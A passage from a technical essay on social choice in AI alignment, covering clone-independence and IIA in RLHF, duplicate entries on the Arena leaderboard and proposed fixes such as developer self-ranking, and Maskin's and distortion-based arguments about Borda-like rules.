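Their third population is a counterexample to the broader claim. The three colours form a cycle, so each has probability 1/3. If green is removed, blue has probability 1 and red has 0, because two of the three people prefer blue to red. The ratio of blue to red was 1 to 1 before green was removed, so the change violates Luce's IIA. It also violates the contraction condition in its usual form, because red could be chosen from all three colours but not from just red and blue.

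Even when the menu is fixed, the relative probabilities of P and R can still depend on how voters rank Q. In the twelve-voter cycle, P has probability 1/2 and R has 1/3. Suppose the four voters who rank Q, R, P change to R, P, Q. No voter has changed how they rank P against R, but R now beats both of the others by 7 to 5 and gets probability 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues define IIA for a rule that picks a single winner, and maximal lotteries fail the natural extension of that definition to probabilities. As long as the cycle remains, the ratio of P's probability to R's depends only on how each does against Q.

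Two other forms of independence do hold. The first concerns comparisons between lotteries, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite it in support of their claim. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) defines the group as preferring one lottery to another when the first has a positive expected majority margin over the second. This comparison depends only on how people rank the alternatives that the two lotteries can produce, so it satisfies a version of Arrow's IIA. However, it is not transitive, since the group still prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. A maximal lottery is one that the group likes at least as much as any other, so which lottery is maximal can depend on every alternative on the menu.

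The second is what Brandl and colleagues call agenda consistency. If a maximal lottery gives an alternative no probability, the lottery remains maximal when that alternative is removed. If a lottery is maximal on each of two menus, it is also maximal on the two combined. So only an alternative with positive probability can be a spoiler. Alternatives outside the Smith set always have zero probability, as do those that every voter ranks below the same rival.

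### Near-copies can still change the lottery

Halpern and colleagues warn that approximate clones can affect a maximal lottery however close they are to being exact clones. Sometimes the only change is in how the clones split their probability. If six of the twelve voters prefer P and six prefer P2, any division of the pair's half of the probability is maximal. If one voter changes sides, the option that the majority now prefers gets all of that half. This hardly matters when the clones are near-identical wordings of an answer.

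The group's total can also collapse if it has a close rival. Suppose 1,000 annotators compare X with Y, and X wins 501 to 499. Then X2 is added, and only two annotators rank Y between X and X2.

| Number of annotators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 499 | X and X2 in either order, then Y |
| 2 | X, Y, X2 |
| 499 | Y, then X and X2 in either order |

X still beats Y by 2 votes, but Y now beats X2 by 2. If 750 annotators prefer X2 to X, the three form a cycle. By the rule for three-way cycles, the probabilities of X, Y and X2 are in the ratio 2 to 500 to 2. Y's probability rises from zero to 99%, leaving less than 1% for X and its near-copy combined.

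That example measures closeness by rankings and lets annotators clearly prefer one wording to the other. Procaccia and colleagues' definition also requires people to value near-copies about equally. If only 501 annotators prefer X2 to X, all three margins are 2 and each response gets a third, so the group's total still falls from 100% to 67%. With more voters, all the differences could be as small a share of the electorate as we like.

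Such a large change can happen only if the original contest is nearly tied. If X had beaten Y by 510 to 490, X2 would have beaten Y as well, and the pair would have kept all the probability. More generally, when the original contest has only one maximal lottery, a sufficiently close copy can change the group's total probability only slightly. But no single standard of closeness works for every population. Delemazure's impossibility result, from the section on real ballots, also means that any rule that follows the majority between two alternatives will have some trouble of this kind.

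A penalty for drifting from the starting model makes these changes less abrupt. Koriyama and Liang prove that, with this penalty, the solution varies smoothly with the pairwise preferences, so a tiny margin can no longer determine the whole outcome. But a stronger penalty also gives more influence to the number of wordings the starting model favours, so developers have to balance sensitivity to small margins against sensitivity to wording counts.

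### Randomness, accuracy and cost

Brandl and colleagues concede that many people would object to electing a president by lottery, and suggest that lotteries suit small decisions that a group makes repeatedly, such as where to have lunch. A chatbot may answer the same question thousands of times, so it would give each answer about as often as its probability implies. But each user may ask only once, and it would be hard to defend giving users contradictory medical advice because annotators' preferences formed a cycle.

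The lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner or when there are ties. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which, on average, fewer than four had any chance of being chosen. But cycles become more common as the number of alternatives grows. In one simulation with 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% of the time with 50. If every possible text is an alternative, there may seldom be a Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that this need not matter, because many summaries of the French Revolution, for example, might be about equally good, and it would be enough for the model to choose among those that a majority prefers to all the rest.

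The opposite complaint is that the lottery is not random enough. If 51% of people have the same favourite answer, it returns that answer every time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves that when a model offers users several answers to choose from, drawing them all from the lottery can be nearly useless, because they may all be the same. The other 49% then never see an answer they prefer. Random dictatorship would serve them better, and under it, too, adding clones of one answer does not hurt the chances of the others. But it would sometimes return an answer that nearly everyone dislikes.

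The preference model's accuracy may be a bigger practical problem. In the running example, A beats B by only 52 to 48. If the model is off by three percentage points and estimates this contest at 49 to 51, it creates a false cycle. A's probability in the lottery then falls by about a third, to 65%, while B gets 32% and C gets 3%.

Copies make such errors more likely. If the estimate for each contest has a standard error of two points, a single B appears to beat A about 16% of the time. With 20 copies of B and independent errors, at least one copy appears to beat A about 97% of the time. A preference model would probably make similar mistakes about similar texts, which would reduce this risk. But the lottery's exact protection against clones applies to the true margins, not to noisy estimates of them.

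The method also takes more computation. A reward model scores each of eight responses once, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 judgments. Some self-play methods guarantee good results only for an average over all the models produced during training, so developers would have to store many models or find a way to combine them. Other methods make the final model converge, but Koriyama and Liang point out that these usually require sampling from a blend of the current model and the starting one, which is difficult to do exactly.

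## Do copies of a model distort AI leaderboards?

Noisy comparisons also cause problems when the alternatives are whole AI models. Arena, a website launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site then reveals the names, and only votes cast before that point affect the rankings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that consumers, investors and technology companies treat these rankings as evidence of quality. A developer would therefore benefit from entering the same model twice if doing so could improve its rank.

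### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, much as developers fit a reward model to annotators' choices, and converts the scores to a scale like that of chess ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of the votes.

Some pairs of models meet more often than others, so the fit gives votes different weights. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give the formula from Arena's original method. It is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with the term for each vote $v$ divided by $q_v$, the probability that Arena draws that pair of models. If $w(v)$ is the winner of the vote and $l(v)$ the loser, the scores $\theta$ minimise

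$$\sum_v \frac{\log\left(1 + e^{\theta_{l(v)} - \theta_{w(v)}}\right)}{q_v}$$

If one pair of models is compared half as often as another, each of its votes gets twice the weight, so every pair counts about equally. When pairs count equally, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks models in the same order as a Borda count (see the section on reward models), so this method is roughly a Borda count.

LMArena's current open-source software, *Arena-Rank*, also reweights votes and can adjust for the style of an answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists two further corrections from May 2026, both for votes requested during an ordinary chat with one model. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to.

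Arena gives every model a different rank and prints a "rank spread" beside it. The spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Arena considers two models tied if their spreads overlap, even though their listed ranks differ.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the rules on submissions. To be listed on the leaderboard, a model must be publicly available, or about to be, and have at least 1,000 votes. Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. The rules set no limit on how similar two entries may be, and near-copies are common. In September 2025 Arena listed versions of the image model Seedream 4 separately because different companies hosted them, and in July 2026 it added Claude Opus 5 at two effort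 settings. Users may well want to compare such versions, so these entries need not be attempts to gain an advantage.

### Mixed tastes and noisy votes

Copies can change a leaderboard for two unrelated reasons, one of which is that people want different things. If A, B and C in the running example were models instead of responses, adding a copy of B would put C ahead of A, as it did in the reward model. Collecting more votes would not help, since the example already counts the whole population. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* that removing one influential model can also reorder many of the others. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) showed in *Leaderboard Hacking* that entries other than copies can shift a Borda-like ranking.

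The other reason is noise, which matters even if all voters have the same tastes. Each copy collects its own votes, so one may score higher by luck, and the developer can advertise that score. If a model meets evenly matched opponents whose scores are known exactly, its score after $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The table shows how far the highest score among several identical copies would exceed their true score on average.

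| Votes per copy | Standard error | Best of two copies | Best of five copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | +6 | +13 |
| 3,000 | 6 points | +4 | +7 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | +2 | +4 |
| 30,000 | 2 points | +1 | +2 |

Small gains can matter because the models are close together. Hays and colleagues report that the top model on Arena beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That is a lead of about 56 points, or an average of about three points per place. A second copy would therefore be worth about two places in that part of the list at 1,000 votes, but less than half a place at 30,000.

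### Two identical entries

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried this on the real site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can process images, without telling Arena that they were the same. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

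Arena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. (It gave the lower score as 1054.) If the margins describe 95% intervals, two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But developers still have an incentive to enter copies, because the strategy relies on this noise. Under Arena's current display, the copies would have overlapping rank spreads but different ranks, and the developer could quote the better one in a press release.

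The test shows that identical models can land several places apart, but one pair of copies is not enough to show how large the usual gain is. Singh and colleagues limited the test to two copies because they did not want to take up more of the voters' time.

Singh and colleagues' better-known complaint is about private testing, a different practice in which Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and then publish only the one they choose. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. These variants may differ in quality, so choosing the highest scorer rewards both luck and real improvement. In another test, two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

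The size of the advantage from private testing is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the model has received enough votes after its release. New votes can correct the score of a single chosen model, but they are less effective against public copies, because all the copies stay on the list and the developer benefits from whichever is ahead at the time.

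### When does a copy pay?

Hays and colleagues analyse the noise problem in a setting that favours Arena's method. Every model has one true quality, every voter chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and each pair of models gets $s$ votes. Each developer has some distinct models and decides how many copies of each to enter. Developers want to come first on leaderboards that matter to them, such as those for all models, models with downloadable weights or models below a certain price, so a company may have reason to enter a model that cannot win overall.

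A copy then has two effects. The "lottery ticket" effect is the extra chance of a lucky score, which always helps the developer. The "new competitor" effect arises because the copy is also a new opponent for every other model, and the votes it attracts shift all the fitted scores slightly. This shift can help or hurt the developer.

The main theorem gives conditions under which a developer gains by adding another copy of a model that has a real chance of winning but is not certain to win. Suppose that at least a share $\varepsilon$ of what the developer cares about consists of leaderboards on which the model comes first with probability at least $\delta$ and some other developer also wins with probability at least $\delta$. Then another copy of the model raises the developer's expected payoff, provided that $s$ and the total number of models are large enough.

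Although noise is the source of the gain, the theorem requires many votes because they keep the new competitor effect small. They also separate models of different quality, so as $s$ grows, fewer models have an uncertain chance of winning and the theorem applies to fewer of them.

The gain from entering copies can be large if many models are equally good. Suppose ten developers each enter one model of the same quality, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters two copies instead, its chance rises to 2/11, or about 18%. With nine copies, its chance is 50%.

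To estimate the gains, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true qualities and simulated new votes. They added between one and five copies of each model in turn and recorded the best rank that any copy reached. On the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and multi-turn conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. The gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which has more votes. The gains were also close to zero for the very best and very worst models, because scores are further apart at the ends of the list and a model near the top has little room to rise.

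These gains come from a simulation that gives every new copy a full set of votes against every other model. A real site has a limited number of visitors, so copies would also take votes away from other comparisons and make the whole ranking noisier.

### Asking developers to rank their own models

The repair that Hays and colleagues propose, You-Rank-We-Rank, doesn't require anyone to detect copies. Each developer submits a ranking of its own models, and Arena fits the scores $\hat{R}$ as before. It then lowers any score that contradicts the developer's ranking:

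$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : k = j \text{ or the developer ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

So a model can never score higher than one that its own developer ranked above it.

The two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, show how this works. Under the present method, the developer's better score is always 1069. Here, the developer must rank the copies before seeing the votes, without knowing which will be luckier. If it ranks the copy with 1069 points first, the scores stand; otherwise both copies get 1052. The better final score is therefore equally likely to be 1069 or 1052, which is what a developer with a single copy could expect.

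It matters that the rule takes the lower score. Weijie Su's similar scheme, which the machine-learning conference ICML tried with authors' rankings of their own papers, in effect averages scores that contradict the author's ranking. With the Aya scores, averaging would give both copies 1060.5 points if the developer guesses wrong and leave 1069 at the top if the guess is right. The developer would still keep half the advantage of entering two copies.

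Hays and colleagues prove that, whatever rankings developers submit, no developer can gain much by departing from one copy of each model. They describe the possible gain as at most of order $1/\sqrt{s}$. The lemma behind this result has another term, though. With $m$ models on the list, it limits the new competitor effect to

$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $C_m$ depends on $m$. The guarantee therefore needs a long list of models as well as many votes. It also assumes that the true qualities lie within a fixed range.

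In the simulations, copying a model did not improve its rank on average under the new rule. A few models in crowded parts of the list still rose by up to two places because of the new competitor effect.

The rule can also make the ranking more accurate. If developers rank their models correctly, the rule cannot increase the largest error among the scores. Suppose every fitted score is within 10 points of the truth. Then the lowest fitted score among a model and those its developer ranks above it is within 10 points of the lowest true score among them, which is the model's own. In the simulations, rankings under the new rule were often closer to the true ranking by dozens of swaps between neighbours. The advantage persisted when developers made mistakes, and disappeared only when their rankings contained about as many wrongly ordered pairs as there were models.

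However, developers may have reasons to give a false ranking. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker one with downloadable weights, and only the weaker one has a chance of winning a leaderboard. If the company honestly ranks the stronger model first, an unlucky score for that model would pull the weaker one down. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard. Honest ranking is then the best choice with any number of votes, but two models might appear in a different order on different leaderboards. Another version of the rule ignores the developer's ranking of two models once their confidence intervals no longer overlap, so enough votes can correct a false or mistaken ranking.

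A more serious problem is that all these results assume developers enter their models at the same time, whereas models arrive on Arena throughout the year. A developer could enter a copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until a copy got a lucky score. The rule would need some limit on how developers can change their rankings before a live site could rely on it.

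Self-ranking also doesn't correct for mixed tastes. If the developer of B enters a second copy in the running example, the rule compares the two copies of B with each other, but C still overtakes A.

### Ratings that ignore redundant entries

Other researchers have designed ratings to handle mixed tastes. In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which uses the same game as a maximal lottery, with models as the alternatives. A model's rating is its average result against an equilibrium strategy. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its probability most evenly. As with maximal lotteries, adding exact copies of a model doesn't change the outcome.

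In the running example, the equilibrium always picks A. Each model's rating is then its margin against A, which is 0 for A, −4 for B and −20 for C, however many copies of B there are. A stays first, but B now ranks above C even though C beats B by 70 to 30. In the twelve-voter cycle, all three alternatives are rated zero. Nash averaging protects the ranking from copies by ignoring every result against models that the equilibrium never picks, and some of those results may matter to users.

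It is also limited to two-player games with strictly opposed interests. Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deviation Ratings* that Arena is more naturally a three-player game, in which two players choose models and the third chooses a prompt. The prompt player might prefer hard prompts, or those that best separate the models. Copies of prompts matter too, since visitors may send many versions of the same request and give one skill too much influence.

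Games like this can have many Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute and to choose between. Marris and colleagues use a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. This is a probability distribution $\sigma$ over the players' joint choices under which no player would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice. The rating of a model $a'$ for player $p$ is what that player would gain by always choosing it:

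$$r_p(a') = \sum_a \sigma(a)\left[G_p(a', a_{-p}) - G_p(a)\right]$$

Here $G_p$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-p}$ the other players' choices. Ratings are never above zero, and a rating closer to zero is better. To choose one set of ratings, the method makes the highest rating as low as possible, fixes it, and repeats this with the rest. Each step is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. These ratings always exist and are unique, and adding exact copies of models or prompts does not change them.

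Real prompts are seldom exact copies of one another. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested a similar equilibrium rating with up to 1,000 nearly redundant prompts, chosen to be difficult for the models. The equilibrium ratings changed only gradually, while the ordinary chess-style ratings became increasingly skewed. The language model that judged the answers may have favoured Google's Gemini models, so the order of the models is less informative than the stability of the ranking.

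Equilibrium ratings don't remove the lottery ticket effect. Their guarantee covers only copies with identical results, but two copies of a model that collect separate votes will have slightly different results. A lucky copy can still get a better rating than the original, so a leaderboard with few votes would also need something like self-ranking.

Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, uses a simpler method to keep a model's score from depending on its opponents. Arena measures how each model does in its own sessions, for instance whether the user marks the task as a success, and subtracts the average for a common mix of models. A copy could change that mix, but this would raise or lower every score by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. Copies of the same model could still get different scores by chance. According to Releasebot's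 *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena has anchored the leaderboard's scores to a set of established models since 18 November 2026, so that a model's score doesn't fall just because the field improves.

Haghtalab and colleagues question whether one average ranking can serve people with different tastes. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order 1 to 6 and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority, so its top three are the models the minority likes least. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population with identical pairwise results in which every user's favourite is among those three, so nobody could detect the problem from the pairwise totals alone.

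They therefore propose a standard called local stability. A ranking meets it if, for every $k$, there is no model outside the top $k$ that more than a $1/k$ share of users prefer to every model in the top $k$. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer model 6 to everything else, which is more than a third, so model 6 must be in the top three. Copies of model 1 could not push it below third. If model 6 had copies, either it or one of its copies would have to be in the top three, even if its supporters disagreed about which was best.

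Their method meets this standard approximately, but it needs several comparisons from each user, roughly in proportion to $k$, whereas an Arena visitor may vote only once. For a single group of $k$ models, the proven guarantee allows about 16 times the share that exact stability would, so it rules out nothing for groups of 16 or fewer. In experiments based on Arena's data, the method did much better than this guarantee, and the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes violated local stability.

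## Should preference aggregation ignore clones and irrelevant alternatives?

Methods that protect a ranking from copies can discard information, as Nash averaging does. Borda's rule uses all the results, so copies can change its ranking. Whether developers should move away from Borda-like methods depends on what we can learn about two alternatives from people's opinions of the others.

### Why the number of copies should not matter

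In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) call for independence of clones in AI training because two chatbot responses are often very similar. They point out that Borda's rule, which RLHF implicitly uses, "badly violates" this axiom.

Halpern and colleagues give a reason that doesn't depend on the analogy with elections. The number of versions of an answer is partly an accident of sampling. Suppose two teams consult the same annotators about the same question, but one team's dataset has twenty wordings of an answer and the other's has two. If the teams end up with different rewards for unrelated answers, the annotators' preferences can't explain the difference.

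A language model may produce an answer often because many people have written it, so the answer's frequency may be meaningful. But RLHF already accounts for that frequency through the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and it is hard to see why the frequency should also affect the rewards.

This argument supports independence of clones, but not a ban on all influence from other alternatives. As Conitzer and colleagues note, a rule based on rankings can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only if the group's ranking of two alternatives sometimes depends on other alternatives. Designers therefore have to choose which kinds of influence to allow.

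### When a third option is evidence

Maskin objects that Arrow's IIA excludes evidence about how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. In one of his examples, 45% of voters rank three alternatives in the order X, Z, Y and 55% rank them Y, X, Z. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, X beats Y by 245 to 210 for every 100 voters. If the 45% instead rank them X, Y, Z, then Y beats X by 255 to 245. No voter has changed their ranking of X against Y, so Arrow's IIA forbids the reversal. Maskin thinks the reversal is reasonable, because people who put Z between X and Y probably prefer X to Y more strongly than people who rank the two next to each other.

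The argument assumes an observer who has no information that distinguishes the alternatives. Utility measures how much a person values something, and for this observer any three levels of utility are equally likely to belong to X, Y and Z in any order. If Z is in the middle, the gap between X and Y is the whole distance from the highest level to the lowest, and otherwise it is part of that distance. For example, if the utilities are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the gap averages 1/2 when Z is in the middle and 1/4 when it isn't.

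Maskin therefore proposes a modified condition. Suppose that, from one profile to another, each person keeps X and Y in the same order, with the same number of alternatives between them. The group must then rank X and Y the same way in both profiles.

The modified condition still rules out ordinary vote-splitting. Maskin imagines a primary election in which 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% move Rubio from first place to last, Kasich wins. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so the condition requires Kasich and Trump to finish in the same order both times, and plurality violates it. Instant runoff also violates the condition.

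Maskin's main theorem is about rules that produce a group ranking for every profile, without sudden jumps as the shares of voters change. It shows that Borda's is the only such rule that satisfies the modified condition and the following requirements:

- It treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally.
- Extra support for an alternative never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour.
- If separate groups of voters have the same strict ranking, its top alternative also comes top when the groups are combined.

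Whether the modified condition leaves only Borda depends on what else is required of the rule. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda. For more than three candidates and finitely many voters, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies the paper's version of the conditions, treats voters equally and respects unanimity.

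Borda violates independence of clones, so no rule can satisfy both that axiom and all of Maskin's conditions. Maskin can still say that Borda prevents spoilers because of how the paper defines them. It fixes the list of candidates and treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom everybody ranks last. A spoiler changes the result when some voters move it from last place to first, which never changes how many candidates lie between two others. A clone, however, usually enters in the middle of a ballot, where it can change that number.

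Maskin's own example shows the problem. In the original rankings, every voter places Z directly below X, so Z is a slightly inferior clone of X. If Z doesn't run, meaning that everyone ranks it last, Y wins. If Z runs, X wins, although 55% of voters prefer Y to X. This is the teaming effect described in the section on clone-proof voting rules.

The same ballots can therefore be read in two ways. If Z is a distinct option, its position may be evidence of how much people care about the choice between X and Y. If Z is a paraphrase of X, its position is almost no evidence of this, because its utility is almost the same as X's. In the numerical example, the gap between X and Y would then average about a third whether or not Z fell between them.

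Maskin's defence is that a society may choose its voting rule long before it knows which alternatives will arise, so it has no grounds for treating them differently. This is true of writing a constitution, but developers can compare the answers before they fit a reward model. They could then discount the evidence from copies, which is roughly what similarity weights try to do.

Borda's measure of strength is also crude. One person who ranks X two places above Y cancels two people who rank Y one place above X. If a dataset contains twenty wordings of another answer, one annotator who places all of them between X and Y cancels twenty-one annotators who rank Y directly above X.

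Developers who want to know how strongly people feel can collect better evidence. Halpern and colleagues report that it takes at least two comparisons per annotator to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is evenly and strongly divided, and that two are enough under mild assumptions. The time people take to choose also carries some information. Developers could ask for ratings instead, but Maskin objects that people can exaggerate them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two evaluators give a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. By reporting 0, the third can lower the average from 5 to 4, though the median would stay at 6. Annotators who are paid for their time and don't care about the outcome have less reason to exaggerate.

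### Judging methods by how well people do

A different objection is that axioms matter less than how much people benefit from the model. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, an idea from voting theory. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y)-u(y')))$. A larger $\eta$ means that choices follow utilities more reliably. The distortion of a training method is

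$$\sup \frac{\text{highest average utility that any allowed model achieves}}{\text{average utility of the trained model}}$$

where the supremum covers all possible populations. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, users get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

The table gives the bounds for large $\eta$, assuming unlimited data. "Limited drift" means the trained model must stay within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the starting model.

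| Method | Distortion with unlimited drift | Distortion with limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per user | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η |

The exact figure for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.5 when $\eta$ is 5. For RLHF with unlimited drift, the upper bound is the square of this, or about 6.4. With limited drift, RLHF's distortion can even be unbounded for a fixed $\eta$ if developers choose the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way.

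Some loss is unavoidable because a choice between two responses reveals little about large differences in utility. Suppose $\eta$ is 10 and 32% of users value one response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 68% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits almost exactly 50 to 50, but the distinctive response has an average utility of 0.32, and the others have about 0.07. No amount of this comparison data would identify it as the best. If the other responses were paraphrases of one another, though, a developer could see this from their texts and at least treat them as one answer.

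Copies can also produce the exponential loss, as an example adapted from Gölz and colleagues shows, with $\eta$ equal to 5.

| Response | Utility for 95% of users | Utility for 5% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| K | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

J beats K in 69% of comparisons. Both nearly always lose to L, but K does slightly better against it, winning 5.6% of the time to J's 4.2%. With one copy of L in the data, J has a much higher Borda score than K, but with 30 copies, K's score is higher. Suppose the starting model almost never produces L, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that. The trained model then produces either J or K, and the extra copies of L switch it from J to K, which lowers average utility from about 0.19 to 0.05.

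In the original construction, L appears in the data far more often than the other responses, but Gölz and colleagues note in a footnote that copying L would have the same effect. So concern for welfare can be a reason to want independence of clones.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) defends RLHF. It traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model produces. For a version of RLHF that limits the size of the rewards, distortion in a representative case grows roughly in proportion to $\eta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Over-representing an answer a hundredfold gives a logarithm of 4.6, and over-representing it ten-thousandfold gives only 9.2. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible, a case that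 Gölz and colleagues had left open.

This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of responses from the model they then train, but less so for those who reuse old datasets or mix answers from several models.

Nearly optimal distortion also doesn't show that copies are harmless, since a method can have it and still reverse the ranking of two responses with similar average utilities whenever someone adds a copy of a third. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how welfare changes when training gives slightly more weight to one person's judgment on one question. At RLHF's solution, these effects average to zero, whereas maximum welfare would require each effect to be zero. Duplicating a comparison gives it more weight, so a duplicate may raise or lower welfare.

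Distortion alone is also a questionable guide. When voters report exact rankings, plurality has the lowest distortion of any deterministic rule, up to a constant factor, while Borda and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion. Gölz and colleagues regard such results as a weakness of the traditional approach, and few people would take them as a reason to return to plurality.

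Average utility is also only one way to judge what is good for a group. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about fairness may prefer the first response.

Developers don't have to choose between welfare and independence of clones. Maximal lotteries have the best possible distortion when each user makes one comparison, and exact clones don't affect them. Nash learning has the same distortion even when drift from the starting model is limited, but the starting model then makes the result depend somewhat on the number of wordings.

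### Deciding what counts as the same answer

Similar texts can give opposite advice, such as "Never take this medicine with alcohol" and "Take this medicine with alcohol", so the definition of approximate clones also requires annotators to value both texts about equally. But annotators' preferences can mislead too, since they may rank two medical answers next to each other because they haven't noticed that one contains a wrong dose. Conitzer and colleagues also mention a looser definition, under which two responses are clones if majorities treat them alike in comparisons with every other response. This definition could treat a recipe with peanuts and the same recipe without them as clones, because most people may be indifferent between them, even though the difference could be fatal for the few who are allergic.

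Merging similar answers does more harm than dividing weight between them. Suppose the safe answer about alcohol wins 70% of its comparisons with "Ask a pharmacist" and the dangerous one wins 2%. If developers merge the two, the combined answer appears to win 36%, which is wrong for both. If they divide weight between the two instead, each answer keeps its own comparisons and can get its own reward.

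Deciding when responses count as close is partly a judgment about values. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) give the example of someone who likes answers that are longer and free of gender stereotypes, but cares much more about avoiding stereotypes. A similarity measure that weighted length and stereotypes equally would misrepresent this person's preferences.

Developers largely decide which answers count as clones when they choose an embedding, and annotators have no say. Developers could instead ask annotators whether two answers differ in any way that matters to them, and keep answers separate if the difference might affect someone's safety. Missing a paraphrase may distort some rewards, but treating a warning and its opposite as one answer could get someone hurt.

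### Responses are not candidates on a ballot

Dai and Fleisig doubt that voting axioms apply directly to RLHF. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, the possible responses are unlimited. Each annotator sees only a few, and the annotators may not represent the people who will use the model. The reward model also has to score responses that no annotator has seen.

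Some axioms have no clear equivalent in this setting. For example, requiring a majority's first choice to win has little meaning when nobody ranks all the responses and there is no single winner. Other axioms, such as unanimity, need restating. In Dai and Fleisig's version, if everyone in the population values one response above another by more than some margin, the reward model must also score it higher by more than that margin, even if both responses are new.

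Dai and Fleisig restate Condorcet consistency using the average difference in people's rewards for two responses, which changes it from an axiom about majorities to one about welfare. For example, if two people prefer X to Y by 1 point and a third prefers Y to X by 3, the average favours Y although the majority prefers X.

The case for independence of clones seems stronger in RLHF than in elections. A new candidate changes the possible outcomes of an election, because that candidate might win, but adding a response to a dataset only changes which questions the annotators answer, since the model could already have produced that response. Once there is enough data to know what the population prefers, asking again about another wording should make no difference.

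### Does Arrow's theorem rule out democratic alignment?

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can train AI systems democratically while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. To assess this conclusion, we need to know which of Arrow's conditions RLHF has to meet.

| Arrow's condition | Does RLHF have to meet it? | Does the standard reward fit meet it? |
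|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Largely, because developers can't control what people prefer | Yes |
| Social ordering | Only because a reward model gives each response one score | Yes |
| Weak Pareto | It should | Yes if each response can have any score, but not always with linear rewards |
| Non-dictatorship | Yes, if the process is to be democratic | Yes, if many annotators count equally |
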